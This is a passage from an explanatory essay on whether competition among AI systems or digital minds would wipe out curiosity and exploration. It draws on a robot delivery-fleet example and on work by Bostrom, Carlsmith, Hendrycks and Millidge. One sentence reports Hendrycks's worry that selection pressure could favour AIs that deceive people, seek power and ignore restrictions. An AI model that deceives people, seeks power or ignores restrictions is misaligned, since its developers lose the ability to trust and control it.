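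Members in this model never test anything themselves, so exploration here means maintaining a variety of beliefs. The facts also stay the same in the basic version. Conforming quickly usually makes a member better informed, because the official view is more accurate than the average member's beliefs. Members who hold out are therefore usually less well informed, but the diversity they maintain benefits everyone. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, finds that a little staff turnover reduces the harm from conforming too quickly.

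This is a warning for fleets that share weights, because robots that all load the same master copy every night are like members who conform immediately. The fleet in the tunnel example avoids the problem only because its engineers collect every robot's results and then give different robots different theories.

### Whether competition removes curiosity

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers what would happen if minds could copy themselves almost instantly, as AIs and digital copies of human minds might. People do many things for their own sake, including playing games, making art and pursuing scientific discovery. These tendencies helped our ancestors, but in the future the fittest minds might be those that did only dull, repetitive work. Bostrom calls this scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident it won't happen.

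Suppose one group of minds only works and doubles in number every 10 days, while another also plays and doubles every 11. If the two groups start out equal, the players will make up 9% of the population after a year and 0.1% after three. Their numbers would still have grown nearly ten-billion-fold in the first year, so only their share would shrink. Bostrom distinguishes this from a contest in which the players lose their resources and die out. He thinks even a shrinking share would be a disaster, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

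Play could survive if it had some other use. A peacock's tail is useful as a sign of health because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and play might similarly advertise a mind's abilities. Bostrom doubts this would be enough, because digital minds might reproduce without having to attract mates, and auditors could inspect their abilities more easily. He argues that only a single authority without outside rivals, which he calls a singleton, could reliably protect playful minds, for example by taxing their competitors. Any smaller power that did this would fall behind its rivals. A market would not provide enough protection either, since everyone might want such minds to survive but prefer that someone else pay.

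In a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry and asked whether good values have built-in disadvantages in competition. The answer may depend on how easily a group can defend what it has. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in space, which would let slower-growing groups keep their resources.

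In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems already under development. AIs vary, developers copy the successful ones, and some designs spread more than others, so natural selection can act on them. It could act quickly, with several generations passing in minutes. He mainly worries that companies under pressure will choose AIs that deceive people, seek power and ignore restrictions. The argument extends to the loss of curiosity only if curious AIs are less successful than others. In that case, the 30 generations that reduced the explorers in the delivery fleet to 4%, at ten minutes each, could take five hours.

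In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that competition might instead produce curiosity. Humans and other animals evolved under fierce competition, and many play and investigate. Millidge describes play and curiosity as simple drives that help learners leave familiar territory and keep improving. He points out that competition among plankton has produced many species rather than one perfect plankton. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which keeps the population varied.

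In a reply below the talk, one commenter objects, like Soares, that a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need a drive to explore. Such an AI could also drop a habit as soon as it stopped being useful, just as a person might switch to a better kind of calendar. Millidge partly anticipates this when he says that values work as shortcuts for minds that can't calculate everything, and that AIs with enough computing power might not need them. In the discussion, he also agrees that competition doesn't always produce good values.

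Evolutionary history therefore supports the claim that competition can favour exploration, but it is weaker evidence that competition would preserve a love of discovery in machines that can plan. The plankton example is also about variety between species, so it is compatible with a future in which each AI is narrowly specialised and only the population as a whole explores.

Whether competition favours exploration depends partly on who does the searching and who benefits from it. Suppose a robot that makes 100 deliveries a month gives up 10 of them to search for a shortcut, which then adds 15. If the robot keeps the shortcut to itself, it makes 105 deliveries while its rivals make 100, so explorers spread. If rivals can copy the shortcut immediately, they make 115 while the explorer still makes 105, so explorers disappear and the discoveries stop. Millidge's argument holds only if curious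 agents gain at least as much from exploring as they lose by it, while Bostrom's holds only if playful agents lose more than they gain from play.

Fast selection can also remove explorers before they benefit from their discoveries. If the company replaced its robots every ten minutes and a shortcut took a week to find, explorers that started as half the fleet would make up less than a thousandth of it within 11 hours. Animals that evolved curiosity usually had much of a lifetime to benefit from it. With the rapid generations Hendrycks describes, AIs might not have that time unless developers judged them over a longer period.

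The outcome also changes if selection acts on whole fleets. In a fleet of 500, one explorer that found the shortcut would lose its owner 10 deliveries a month and gain 7,500. Competition between owners would then favour fleets that kept an explorer, even though the explorer made fewer deliveries than any other robot in its fleet.
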